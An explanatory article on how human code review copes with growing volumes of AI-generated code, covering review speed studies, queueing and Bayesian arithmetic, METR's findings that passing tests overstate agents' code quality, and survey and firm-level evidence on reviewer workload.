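# Human review of AI-generated code as its volume grows

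## What is code review for, and what changes when a model writes the code?

In code review, someone other than the author examines a change to a program before it is added. Software companies and open-source projects (whose code anyone may read and offer changes to) have relied on code review for decades, partly to catch mistakes and partly so that more than one person knows how each piece of the software works. For most of that time nearly all authors were people, but since 2025 a growing share of new code has come from coding agents, AI systems that write, run and revise code on their own from an instruction. An agent can write code much faster than anyone can read it.

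### One small change, from request to merge

Suppose customer service staff at an online shop want a list of all orders placed between two dates, and a developer takes on the job. She builds on existing code. The shop's website runs on a framework, which is reusable code that sets a program's structure and calls the parts the developer supplies. When a browser requests the orders page, the framework receives the request, checks who is logged in and runs the function she wrote for that page. To turn typed text such as "31 March" into a date, she uses a library, which is reusable code that her own program calls to do a defined job. She writes perhaps forty lines herself, which read the two dates, fetch the matching orders from the database and lay them out in a table.

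She also writes an automated test, a short program that runs the new code on known input and compares the result with the right answer. Her test puts three invented orders into an empty database and requests those from 1 to 31 March. The code returns two orders, as it should, so the test passes.

Now she opens a pull request, a set of changes she submits for review (some companies call it a diff, and Google calls it a changelist). *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes what usually happens next. The author or a software tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the changed lines and comment on them. The author replies and revises. The reviewers then accept the change, reject it or wait for another round. Once they accept it, someone merges it into the codebase everyone shares.

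The reviewer of the orders page has two comments. The first is that her colleague's code treats "31 March" as midnight at the start of that day, so the list will omit every order placed later on the 31st. The test did not catch this because all three invented orders fell in the middle of a month. Programmers see code like this all the time. A useful name for it is plausible code, meaning code that reads well, runs and often passes its tests, whether or not it does what is needed. She also asks whether the staff want the date of the order or the date of dispatch, which no test could settle because only the staff know. The developer asks them, corrects both points, and merges the change the next day.

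### From inspection meetings to comment threads

Code review used to be a much more elaborate process. Michael Fagan set out the first formal version, called inspection, at IBM in 1976. *The End of Code Review* (2026) lists its stages as planning, overview, preparation, inspection, rework and follow-up. People met in a room at a set time, with defined roles such as moderator and reviewer. The process could take up to three percent of a project's total effort, which was considered a lot at the time.

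A lighter kind of review replaced it. Bacchelli and Bird, who studied review at Microsoft, popularised the term "modern code review" in 2013. They defined it as review that is informal, tool-based and regular, as quoted in *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025). Gerrit and Review Board are tools for this kind of review, and GitHub built the same idea into its pull requests. Some organisations wrote guidelines for doing it well. Google's, as described in *An Industrial Experience Report on Retro-inspection* (2022), have one part for the reviewer and another for the author, with advice on preparing a submission and handling comments.

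Inspection meetings had preparation time built into their schedule. A reviewer now reads alone, when she chooses, and can click "approve" after an hour's study or after ten seconds without anyone seeing how long she took. This makes review easy and flexible, but it also lets people read less of the code when there is more of it, without any visible change in the process.

### What review delivers

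The two comments on the orders page illustrate two purposes of review: finding defects, and checking that the design and intent are right. The review also had benefits that nobody wrote down. A second person now knows how the page filters its results and could repair it while the author is on holiday, and two people share responsibility if it breaks. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, adds that review comments teach junior engineers how experienced colleagues think. Reviewers learn from authors too, according to research reviewed in *The Upper Bound of Information Diffusion in Code Review* (2023).

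In a survey of 165 managers and 873 programmers at Microsoft, cited in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review* (2025), both groups named finding defects as their main reason for code review. Whether reviews achieve this is less clear. *The End of Code Review* summarises a study by Bacchelli and Bird in which most comments concerned style, minor improvements and questions about intent. It also cites Czerwonka and colleagues, again writing about Microsoft, who concluded that reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep errors of logic. However, *The End of Code Review* argues for letting coding agents replace human inspection, so a negative reading of the evidence helps its case. *Attitudes, Beliefs, and Development Data Concerning Agile Software Development Practices* (2019) repeats a much more favourable figure, that peer reviews routinely catch around 60% of defects.

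Much probably depends on what counts as a defect. The missing last day of March is a defect that a reviewer can see in the forty lines in front of her. If the new page slowed down a nightly billing job elsewhere in the system, she would have to know about the job already, because the pull request would not mention it. Counting her comments would not show whether defects were fixed, either. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that a useful comment can lead to an incomplete repair, and that a later change can undo a good one.

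The disagreement affects whether people think human review is still needed. If review exists to find defects, a model that finds more of them than a person does could take over the job, and this kind of AI review is already common. Houck argues that this conclusion looks inevitable only to someone who has forgotten that review also spreads knowledge, builds collective ownership and teaches. Weak evidence that people find deep bugs is therefore a reason to doubt only one of the justifications for human review.

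### What a reviewer could take for granted

Before reading a colleague's pull request, a reviewer used to know that the author had understood the problem at least well enough to write a solution. Writing it had taken an afternoon or so, which meant that the author presumably thought the change was worth making and could submit only a few like it each week. If something looked odd, the reviewer could ask the author, who knew why it was there.

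The developer could instead ask a coding agent for the orders page in two sentences. Within minutes, the agent searches the codebase, writes the forty lines and a test, runs the test, fixes what fails and opens a pull request with a tidy description. On the reviewer's screen, this pull request looks much like the earlier one.

Whatever the developer does next, the effort that used to limit the volume of code is gone. Houck cites the example of Meta, where developers submitted 51% more changes a month than a year before. The existence of a pull request also no longer shows that anybody cared much about it. One engineer whom Newman and colleagues interviewed complained that people push out whatever the agent produced and expect others to act as "the checks and balances". Osmani (2026), in *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works*, describes an extreme case in which the maintainers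 of the programming language OCaml turned away an AI-generated pull request of 13,000 lines because nobody had time to review it, though the code was not necessarily bad.

When a model writes the code, the author understands the change only if she reads it. Newman and colleagues have the best evidence on how often authors skip that reading. They interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational company and then surveyed 2,590 more in July and August 2026. Among respondents who could compare with the time before AI-assisted writing, 49% said they now more often met authors who could not explain or justify a change, and 26% said less often. One interviewee said the typical answer to a "why" question was "AI just did this and I left it like that." Reviewers also have to work out what a change is for, and 56% said they now spend more effort verifying that a pull request addresses the right problem,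 while 15% disagreed.

Authors are also less able to answer reviewers' questions, though this change is less clear-cut. An author can pass a question to her agent and get an answer, but an agent in a fresh session has only the code and any notes from the earlier session, which is roughly what the reviewer has. One interviewee described trying to coach an agent this way, with the author as go-between, until it became clear that the agent could not do the task.

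Some of the survey's results were positive. Descriptions lacking the needed context had become less common according to 47% of respondents and more common according to 20%. Slightly more respondents saw an improvement than a decline in how well authors' revisions dealt with their comments. An agent writes a full description every time, which may explain the first result, but it also means that a good description is no longer a sign that the author understood the change. The survey relies on what people at one company remembered and perceived, and its response rate was about 9%, so the direction of the answers is more reliable than the exact percentages.

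Reviewers also used to decide how closely to read based on what they knew of the author, so a senior colleague with a good record got a lighter look. This stops working when nobody can tell how much of the thinking the colleague did. One interviewee said that every pull request now needs "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code". The agent therefore adds to the amount of code while removing the reviewer's main way of deciding what to read closely.

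An author can repair some of this. Osmani proposes a short "PR contract" for each pull request: what the change does and why, in a sentence or two; proof that it works, such as test results or screenshots; how risky it is and which parts a model generated; and one or two places where a human opinion would help. He argues that an author who cannot fill this in does not understand the change well enough to ask anyone else to approve it. By filling it in, the author shows what the reviewer used to assume, but the code itself still takes little effort to produce.

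### How much of the code models now write

The companies that build the models report the highest shares of AI-written code. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote over 80% of the code it merged in May, up from the low single digits before it released its coding agent, Claude Code, as a preview in February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Its leaders had given a higher figure, 90% or more, which included scripts and experimental code.

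Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), wrote in *Cloud Next '26* in April that 75% of all new code at the company was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* traces the series back to 25% in October 2024. Pichai did not define the measure, and "AI-generated" could also include a model finishing a line that a person had begun. Computer Weekly reported a measure that seems narrower: the finance chief of Alphabet, Google's parent, said early in 2026 that coding agents wrote about half of its code.

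Both companies sell coding tools and are reporting on themselves, and their figures of 80% and 75% measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the companies. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that 2025 press reports of AI writing 90% of Anthropic's code were not true at the time. Reported shares elsewhere have been much lower. Fortune (2026) cites about 30% at Microsoft in April 2025, and a study in *Science* that estimated that AI wrote about 29% of American Python functions on GitHub.

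Later figures are higher but vaguer. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share sale, on 26 October. In it, the company says Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to its codebase in September, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. But Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic does not define a "contribution" and concedes that no third party has verified several of its metrics. The rise from 80% to 90% may partly reflect a change in what was measured. Google has dropped its number. Pichai said in October that the 75% figure had become "like meaningless" because AI now influences every part of the code that Google's engineers touch, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences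 almost all code at Google*.

The amount of code matters more for review than the share. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. According to the October filing, the average engineer contributed more than 45 times the 2024 volume in the third quarter, though again the two figures may not count the same thing. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity because it measures quantity over quality, but quantity determines how much code there is to review. If each engineer produces eight times as much code and the number of engineers stays the same, each must read eight times as much, read less carefully, or leave some of it unread. Anthropic reports that human review has already become a bottleneck.

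How much code can a person review carefully in a day, and what happens to the rest? The orders page used a framework and a library that its reviewer never opened. How much reading do such trusted components save her, and can she infer anything from them about the forty new lines? If nobody will read those lines, what could replace reading them?

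## How much code can one person check, and what makes plausible code hard to check?

A careful reviewer would take about eight minutes to check the forty lines of the orders page, assuming she reads 300 lines an hour. That rate is within the range recommended in studies of code review, but those studies are old and cover code that people wrote.

### How fast careful reading goes

The best-known figures come from a study at Cisco that SmartBear, a company that sells review software, finished in 2006. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* is the company's own account of it. Over ten months, 50 developers on three continents used SmartBear's tool to review every change to MeetingPlace, a conferencing product, before it went into the codebase. Across 2,500 reviews, the tool recorded the number of lines, the time people spent and the defects they logged.

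SmartBear judged reviews by defect density, the number of defects reviewers found per thousand lines. Density dropped sharply once a change was longer than 200 lines, so SmartBear advised 200 as a good limit and 400 as the absolute maximum. Density also dropped as people read faster, so SmartBear set the top speed at 400 to 500 lines an hour. It thought that anyone going faster than 1,000 probably wasn't looking at the code at all. In a blog post about the study, Conley quotes the finding that density was below average in 87% of cases when reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour.

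These numbers are a flawed measure of human ability. Developers in the study found about 15 defects an hour. At that rate, someone who reads 300 lines an hour finds 50 defects per thousand lines, while someone who reads 1,000 finds 15. So density would fall with speed even if fast and slow readers found the same number of defects per hour. SmartBear also didn't assign changes to reviewers at random. A change that renames one function in a hundred files is long, quick to read and unlikely to contain many defects. Some of the reviews must have been of this kind or simply enormous, because 3.2 million lines over 2,500 reviews is an average of 1,280 lines, more than three times the recommended maximum.

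The evidence on fatigue is thinner. SmartBear recommends stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. The article bases this partly on its other two limits, arguing that if reviewers should cover no more than 400 lines at once, and no faster than 400 lines an hour, they should review for no longer than an hour. This doesn't follow, because a reviewer who takes two hours over 400 lines respects both limits. The article also cites a general finding that concentration drops after 60 to 90 minutes of demanding work, and Conley reports that the full study noted a stark drop in effectiveness after about an hour. That is plausible, but the exact cut-off is less certain than its frequent repetition suggests.

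Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, used a better measure: an estimate of the share of a program's defects that a review removed. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, from the Personal Software Process, a method in which developers keep detailed records of their own work and defects. At the recommended rate of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two-thirds of those in their designs. The reading rate still mattered after controlling for developers' ability, so the effect isn't just due to better developers reading more slowly.

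The developers in that study, however, were reviewing their own programs, so they already knew what the code was for. A colleague has to work that out, which presumably takes longer, but may also notice a mistaken assumption that the author would repeat when reviewing. Even slow, deliberate reading seems to leave a good share of the defects in place, and this was already a problem before the volume of code went up.

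### When more code arrives than people can read

Developers spend more than six hours a week on review on average, according to work by Bosu and Carver that *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) cites. Suppose a team is slightly more generous than that: five reviewers give 8 hours a week each and read 300 lines an hour. Their review capacity, the amount of code they can examine with care in a given time, is then

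5 × 8 × 300 = 12,000 lines a week.

Now the team adopts coding agents and 20,000 lines arrive each week. If the reviewers keep to their careful pace, they read 12,000 lines and leave 8,000 (40%) unread. To read everything in the same 40 hours, they have to read 500 lines an hour, which is the top of SmartBear's range and two and a half times the rate that Kemerer and Paulk found effective. Reading everything at the careful pace would take about 67 hours a week, or more than 13 hours per reviewer.

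These inputs are all assumptions, and the result is sensitive to them. If each reviewer spends 6 hours reading 200 lines an hour, capacity is 6,000 lines and 70% of the code goes unread. Requiring two people to read every change would halve capacity again.

If reviewers really find a fixed number of defects per hour whatever their speed, a team with 40 hours will find as many by skimming all of the code as by reviewing some of it carefully and skipping the rest. But skipping has the advantage that the team knows which code it didn't review, whereas after skimming nobody can say which parts got real attention. The team can also choose what to skip, for example by leaving the internal reporting page unread and spending its hours on the payment code.

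For larger increases, neither option allows much real review. If this team had been working exactly at capacity and its output rose eightfold, as it did for the typical Anthropic engineer, 96,000 lines would arrive each week. Reading them all in 40 hours would mean reading 2,400 lines an hour. Even if all five did nothing but review for 40 hours a week, each would need to read 480 lines an hour.

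Some teams limit the size of each pull request. A developer in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), a study of how developers discuss AI-assisted work, mentions colleagues who won't review anything over 500 lines. A limit like this makes sense if attention fades during a long review, and a small change is easier to understand. But splitting a 2,000-line change into four pull requests still leaves 2,000 lines to read, so the limit reduces the amount of code to review only if it leads developers to submit less.

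### Why the queue grows before capacity runs out

A team can fall behind on reviews even when it has enough hours on paper. If the average pull request is 200 lines long, a team that can review 12,000 lines a week can handle 60 pull requests, at 40 minutes each. It can still fall behind when only 58 arrive a week, because they don't arrive evenly. Reviewers can't save the unused time from days when nothing comes in for days when a dozen arrive together.

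The simplest model in queueing theory gives the average time a pull request spends in the system, from submission to the end of its review:

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With a capacity of 60 pull requests a week and 50 arrivals, the average time in the system, W, is 1/10 of a week, or half a working day. With 58 arrivals, W is 1/2 of a week, or two and a half working days. A 16% rise in arrivals therefore makes the time in the system five times as long. The average number of pull requests waiting or under review is arrivals multiplied by W, so it rises from 5 to 29. At 59 arrivals, W is a full week. At 60 or more, the formula no longer applies because the queue keeps growing.

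The formula assumes that pull requests arrive at random and independently of each other, at a steady average rate. It assumes that review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that the whole team acts as one reviewer who takes pull requests one at a time in order of arrival, and that nobody withdraws a change or speeds up when the queue gets long. The result is a long-run average, so a team that has only been busy for a week won't have reached it yet.

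Real teams break most of these assumptions, though some matter less than one would think. If the five people review separately from one shared queue, the standard formula for several servers gives about 0.15 weeks at 50 arrivals and 0.54 weeks at 58, so the time still rises steeply. Repeat readings matter more. The simple model assumes one reading per pull request. If one in five needs a second reading as long as the first, 50 pull requests require 60 readings, which uses up all the capacity the team seemed to have to spare.

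The least realistic assumption is probably that reviewers keep the same pace while 29 colleagues wait for them. People under that pressure tend to read faster, which would keep the queue short. A manager who watched only waiting times might then conclude that reviewers were coping well.

### What polish used to tell a reviewer

Reviewers who can't read everything equally closely have to choose which code to check most carefully. They go by what they know about the author and how the code looks. Sensible names, a full set of tests and up-to-date documentation used to take effort, and a developer who made that effort had usually also thought about edge cases, such as what happens on the last day of the month. These signs didn't prove the code was right, but they were useful because careless authors mostly didn't make the effort.

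Coding agents produce all of it by default, for sound and unsound code alike. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause after seeing some evidence, shows how much a reviewer loses. The figures here are invented. Suppose 20% of changes are faulty, and that polish appears on 90% of the sound changes but only 30% of the faulty ones. The probability that a polished change is faulty is then

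(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.78 = 7.7%.

Now suppose agents write the changes and polish appears on 90% of both kinds. The same calculation gives 0.18 / 0.90 = 20%, which is what the reviewer would have guessed before opening the pull request. Out of 100 changes, the numbers look like this:

| | Polished and sound | Polished and faulty | Unpolished and sound | Unpolished and faulty |
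|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish reflects care | 72 | 6 | 8 | 14 |
| Polish appears on everything alike | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |

The loss matters most for the untidy changes. In the first row, a reviewer with time for only 22 careful readings could pick the 22 unpolished changes, which include 14 of the 20 faulty ones. In the second row, choosing by appearance does no better than chance, so 22 careful readings would cover four or five faulty changes on average. She would read about a third as many faulty changes for the same effort, even though the code is just as faulty as before.

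The example keeps the share of faulty changes fixed at 20%, but a good agent might make fewer mistakes than the people it replaces. The share would have to fall to 7.7% for a polished change to be as safe as it used to be. If it fell by less, the code would be better on average, but reviewers who trusted polished changes as much as before would be wrong more often.

Something similar may apply to explanations. In about 15% of the Cisco reviews, authors had annotated their changes with comments for the reviewer, and reviewers found hardly any defects in those changes. AgileConnection gives two possible reasons. Authors may have found their own mistakes while explaining the code, or the comments may have made reviewers passive, so that they checked whether the code did what the comment said but not whether it should. SmartBear examined 300 of the annotated reviews and settled on the first reason,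 partly because reviewers often argued with the comments. But when an agent writes the explanation, the author doesn't go back over the code, so that benefit may well disappear, while a fluent comment could still steer the reviewer.

### What it means when the tests pass

Tests seem like a more reliable sign of code quality than tidiness, since a program either passes or fails. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two studies comparing test results with the judgement of people who read the code.

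In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' own developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed the developers' own tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the agent's pull requests, one per task, and judged that none was ready to merge.

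Only 4 of those 15 had passed all the tests, and one of the four still got the core function wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had documentation that was missing or below the project's standard. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to bring each one up to standard. These are rough judgements by METR's staff, who did not maintain either project, and four pull requests is a tiny sample. Both projects are also unusually strict about documentation and testing.

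METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) is larger and better designed. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, and it scores a model's solution by running tests. METR recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project. Two were from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 pull requests, covering 95 of the problems, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. METR paid the maintainers by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly, and did not tell them which changes came from a model.

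The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the same projects had accepted years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. This was partly because they couldn't run the usual automated checks. METR also attributes some of the gap to subjective judgement, because the maintainers rated most of the human changes as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable. Competent reviewers can evidently disagree about the same sound change, so a reviewer's approval is a noisy test.

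METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. After the adjustment, the models' test scores were still 24 percentage points higher on average than their scores from maintainers. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

Some of them failed to fix the problem or broke something else, but maintainers rejected others for verbose code or for ignoring the project's conventions, so this doesn't mean that half of them were wrong. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, and because pytest had only one reviewer, there is no way to tell whether the project or the person was stricter. Each model had a single attempt, while a human contributor would normally get comments and revise. METR says it isn't claiming that agents are unable to pass review. The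 newest models in the study date from 2025, and later ones might do better.

Despite those limits, the two studies suggest that polish was still a useful signal for experts in 2025. Maintainers who knew the codebase could see that much of the agents' code was badly finished, although tidy formatting had become a weaker signal for someone who only glanced at it. Polish may become less useful to experts too. According to METR, Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality. As agents learn each project's conventions, fewer changes will have the untidiness that makes a reviewer suspicious, and some of the tidy changes will still be wrong.

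The studies also suggest that lines per hour is a poor measure of review work. The human changes in the SWE-bench sample averaged about 17 lines, which take less than four minutes to read at 300 lines an hour. But a change that small can still break something elsewhere in scikit-learn, and a maintainer can tell whether it does only because she already knows the code outside the pull request. For changes like these, estimates based on changed lines will therefore overstate how much one person can review.

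In both METR studies, people wrote the tests that decided whether a model passed. In everyday work, the agent often writes the tests too. If it misunderstands "orders up to 31 March", it can make the same mistake in the code and the test, and the test will pass even though the code is wrong. A pass is then weaker evidence that the code is correct than it was in METR's studies, where it already left a lot of doubt.

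### What developers think is happening

METR's maintainers were paid to be thorough, and ordinary reviewers may behave differently. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) tried to infer how from what developers write in public. They collected 38,709 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads, and randomly sampled 3,100 of the relevant ones from 2025 and 2026. A language model labelled the claims in each document and attached a quotation to every label. The researchers then used the labels to build a causal model, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 relationships.

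One factor that makes generated code hard to check is "surface plausibility", meaning that the code looks clean and idiomatic. The theory is that this makes reviewers read less closely and miss more. One developer wrote that "polish can lower the reviewer's guard". Having more code to review has the same effect, because reviewers give each change less attention, and they get tired and care less about doing the job well. Reviewers who read less closely also learn less from reviewing, which would make them worse at it later.

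A reviewer who distrusts generated code, by contrast, reads it more closely and catches more. In the Bayes example, she has noticed that polish is no longer good evidence that code is correct, and has gone back to assuming that 20% of changes are faulty. But Agarwal and colleagues also say that skepticism slows reviewers down, so a team already short of reading time can review only some of its changes this closely.

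Agarwal and colleagues describe their theory as proposed and say they have confirmed none of its relationships. People who write about AI online read each other, so a claim that appears in hundreds of the 3,100 documents may come from a few people's experience. Some of the posts come from companies selling review tools, and models may have written others. The labelling model may also have mislabelled documents, and the researchers concede that another team might have drawn the diagram differently. The theory is most useful as a list of things to measure. Many developers share the reasonable hypothesis that polished code makes reviewers careless, but their opinions can't show how large the effect is.

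The same researchers also sampled 3,000 GitHub projects that had both human and agent-written pull requests, and managed to trace 2,860 of them. In mid-2025, people merged over half of agent-written pull requests with no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to roughly the 14% that is normal for human-written ones. If rising volume simply wore reviewers down, one would expect the share to have grown.

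However, Yu and colleagues, whom Agarwal and colleagues cite, followed individual reviewers over time and found that they approved more of the agents' code and commented less. Both results can be true, because a project can start requiring human review of every change while each review gets shorter. The GitHub data record only that somebody reviewed a change, not how carefully. Agent-written pull requests did get less discussion, with half receiving no review comments, compared with 38% of human-written ones.

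It is also unclear who counts as a reviewer. In 40% of agent-written pull requests, the only person in the discussion was the developer who had submitted the change, compared with 21% of human-written ones. That developer is a second reader if the agent counts as the author, but is checking her own work if the agent counts as her tool. Among projects that merged changes without review, the rate of unreviewed merges was 69% for agents' changes to tests and 25% for bug fixes. Skipping review of tests saves time, and a bad test can't break the product directly, but reviewers rely on those tests when they decide how closely to read everything else.

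## What happened to review in companies where output rose?

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers reached the target in the tenth month, but the number of reviewers grew far less than the number of merged pull requests.

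### How much of the increase came from AI

In early 2025, the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month, and by April 2026 the figure was 44.3. The rise could also have had causes other than developers adopting AI, since the models improved over the same months, the mix of work may have changed, and everyone knew about the target. To isolate the effect of adopting AI, He and colleagues used the fact that developers started at different times, which they dated from the usage logs of two coding tools, Cursor and Claude Code.

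Suppose Ana starts using AI in July and Ben in October, and both used to open 20 pull requests a month. In August, Ana opens 25 and Ben 22. Whatever raised Ben's output by 10% (perhaps the target, or an easier month) probably raised Ana's by the same proportion, so only the increase from 22 to 25, about 14%, counts as the effect of AI. A study by He and colleagues made this kind of comparison for the 564 developers who had been active in at least three months. According to the logs, 113 of them never took up AI.

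The method works only if Ana and Ben would have changed in the same way without AI. Output was flat in the months before each developer started using AI, which supports the assumption. But Ana could still have decided in July both to work harder and to try the new tools.

On the preferred estimate, a developer's output rose by about 12% when she started using AI and then kept rising with use. By April 2026 it was about 46% higher than it would have been without AI. The later part of that gain is only a correlation, because developers who produce more also use the tools more. A less strict version of the model gives 72%. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who hadn't yet adopted, give average effects of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that builds up over many months. AI probably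 did raise output, but it is hard to tell by how much from one company, and reviewers had to deal with the whole increase whatever its cause.

People don't seem to have split one change into several, though a target like this also encourages that. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Each developer's monthly output, counted in lines, rose 2.4 times. Some of the extra lines may be padding, since the number of files in a pull request hardly changed, but reviewers still have to read them.

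### Who reviewed the extra code

More people were also writing code by the end, so the company's total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of human reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The company filled most of the gap with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

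He and colleagues also separated human reviews with a written comment from approvals without one. The table applies their percentages to 100 pull requests before the target. The last column is a rough calculation from rounded figures that applies the later percentages to 310 pull requests, to reflect the growth in volume.

| | Before, per 100 | After, per 100 | After, per 310 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human review with a comment | 39 | 21 | 65 |
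| Human approval without a comment | 50 | 47 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 32 | 99 |

The share of pull requests with a human comment nearly halved, but their number rose from 39 to about 65. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, as one would expect if reviewers were already at capacity, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The extra code was either approved without comment or went through with no human review, and the number of pull requests with no human review grew ninefold.

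A reviewer may approve a change without comment because they read it closely and found nothing wrong, or because they never really examined it, which is called a rubber-stamp approval. Nobody recorded how long these reviewers spent, so we can't tell from the study which approvals were rubber stamps. But the changes were getting larger and each person was approving twice as many without comment, so it would be surprising if every change still received as much attention as before.

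Where people did review the agents' work, it took them longer. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Pull requests that the company had labelled AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merge. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so He and colleagues think reviewers were engaging more with the code rather than sending it back for repair. Alternatively, authors may have needed longer to answer questions about code they hadn't written, which would fit the complaints in Newman and colleagues' survey. The labelled changes might also have been harder in ways their size doesn't show.

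### Did the code get worse?

At this company, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo changes already merged, fell slightly, and individual developers' share didn't rise after they started using AI. If people had been catching serious mistakes and then stopped looking, reverts would probably have become more common.

He and his colleagues also checked whether AI-labelled pull requests were followed by more repairs. In the week after one merged, its author was about five percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other pull requests, but also about five points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature. These authors seem to have been busier in general, not just in fixing bugs.

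A University of Chicago study of Cursor's agent found similar results. According to LeadDev, 24 organisations that made the agent their default merged 39% more pull requests than eight similar organisations that hadn't, with no significant rise in reverts in the short run.

This is decent evidence that quality didn't collapse, which is all He and colleagues claim, but weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. Someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and a developer with a coding agent may find it easier to ask for a fix than to undo the change. Bug-fix pull requests per developer rose 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Those fixes might have dealt with old bugs that nobody had had time for, or with new ones the agents had introduced. He and colleagues didn't have the company's issue tracker, which could have helped settle this, or any record of outages. Two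 years is also too short to show much about how hard the code will be to maintain.

If the number of pull requests triples and the share reverted falls only slightly, the total number of reverts still rises a lot. Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams and so has a commercial interest in such findings, reported a similar pattern in June 2025. According to *93 of developers use ai coding tools. productivity hasnt moved*, it found that teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, spent 91% longer on review and had 9% more bugs. If those figures cover the same teams over the same period, each pull request had become less likely to cause a bug, but people using the software would still have encountered more bugs than before.

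### 655 firms where review slowed down

One company with a public target might be unusual. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, two Harvard economists, studied many more in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, gives the results of the version dated 14 November, which covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms from January 2021 to August 2026. The study compares firms before and after they adopted coding agents, making use of their different adoption dates. The comparison of Ana and Ben works the same way, but with people instead of firms.

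After adoption, lines of code rose 44% and pull requests 35.7%. The time from submission to approval rose 56.1%. The wait for a reviewer grew 59.9%, and the review itself took 58.5% longer. These must be separate estimates, since a total can't grow by less than both of its parts. Comments per change rose 38.6%. Firms also moved people from writing code to reviewing it. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The number of bug reports per developer did not change significantly.

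Woodruff had published an essay two days earlier saying that most teams respond to a flood of code by rubber-stamping it. After reading the paper, he withdrew the claim and concluded that the typical firm "responds by reading harder". That conclusion may go too far in the other direction. If review labour rose by 43.4% and pull requests by 35.7%, each pull request got only about 6% more labour, and each line of code got no more than before. Combining separate estimates is risky because each has its own margin of error, but the comparison suggests that much of the 56% is waiting, either for a reviewer to begin or for an author to reply, and that firms put roughly as much reading into each change as before.

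That would still be an achievement, and very different from what happened at the company with the target. The additional comments may mean that reviewers found more to object to. In Chen and Stratton's model, the incoming code is lower in quality, and one of the engineers in their 21 interviews described outages caused by AI-generated changes, after which the company required a senior engineer to approve any generated code. If bug reports stayed flat while the code got worse, that would suggest review works. But bug reports include only the problems somebody chose to file, and the paper has no data on incidents.

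In 82.8% of the reviews in the paper, the reviewer already knew the code. Woodruff infers that hiring alone can't solve the problem, because a new employee knows none of the code. But firms' choice of reviewers doesn't prove that others would review badly. If he is right, review capacity depends on how many people understand each part of the system, and it would gradually fall if people read less of the code.

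The firms are all customers of Jellyfish, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. Chen and Stratton's earlier *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?* used the same data source and sampled clients who had opted into research. Woodruff suspects that companies willing to pay for this kind of monitoring are more disciplined than most. Jellyfish describes the two economists as its collaborators and promotes their results, though this doesn't make the results wrong.

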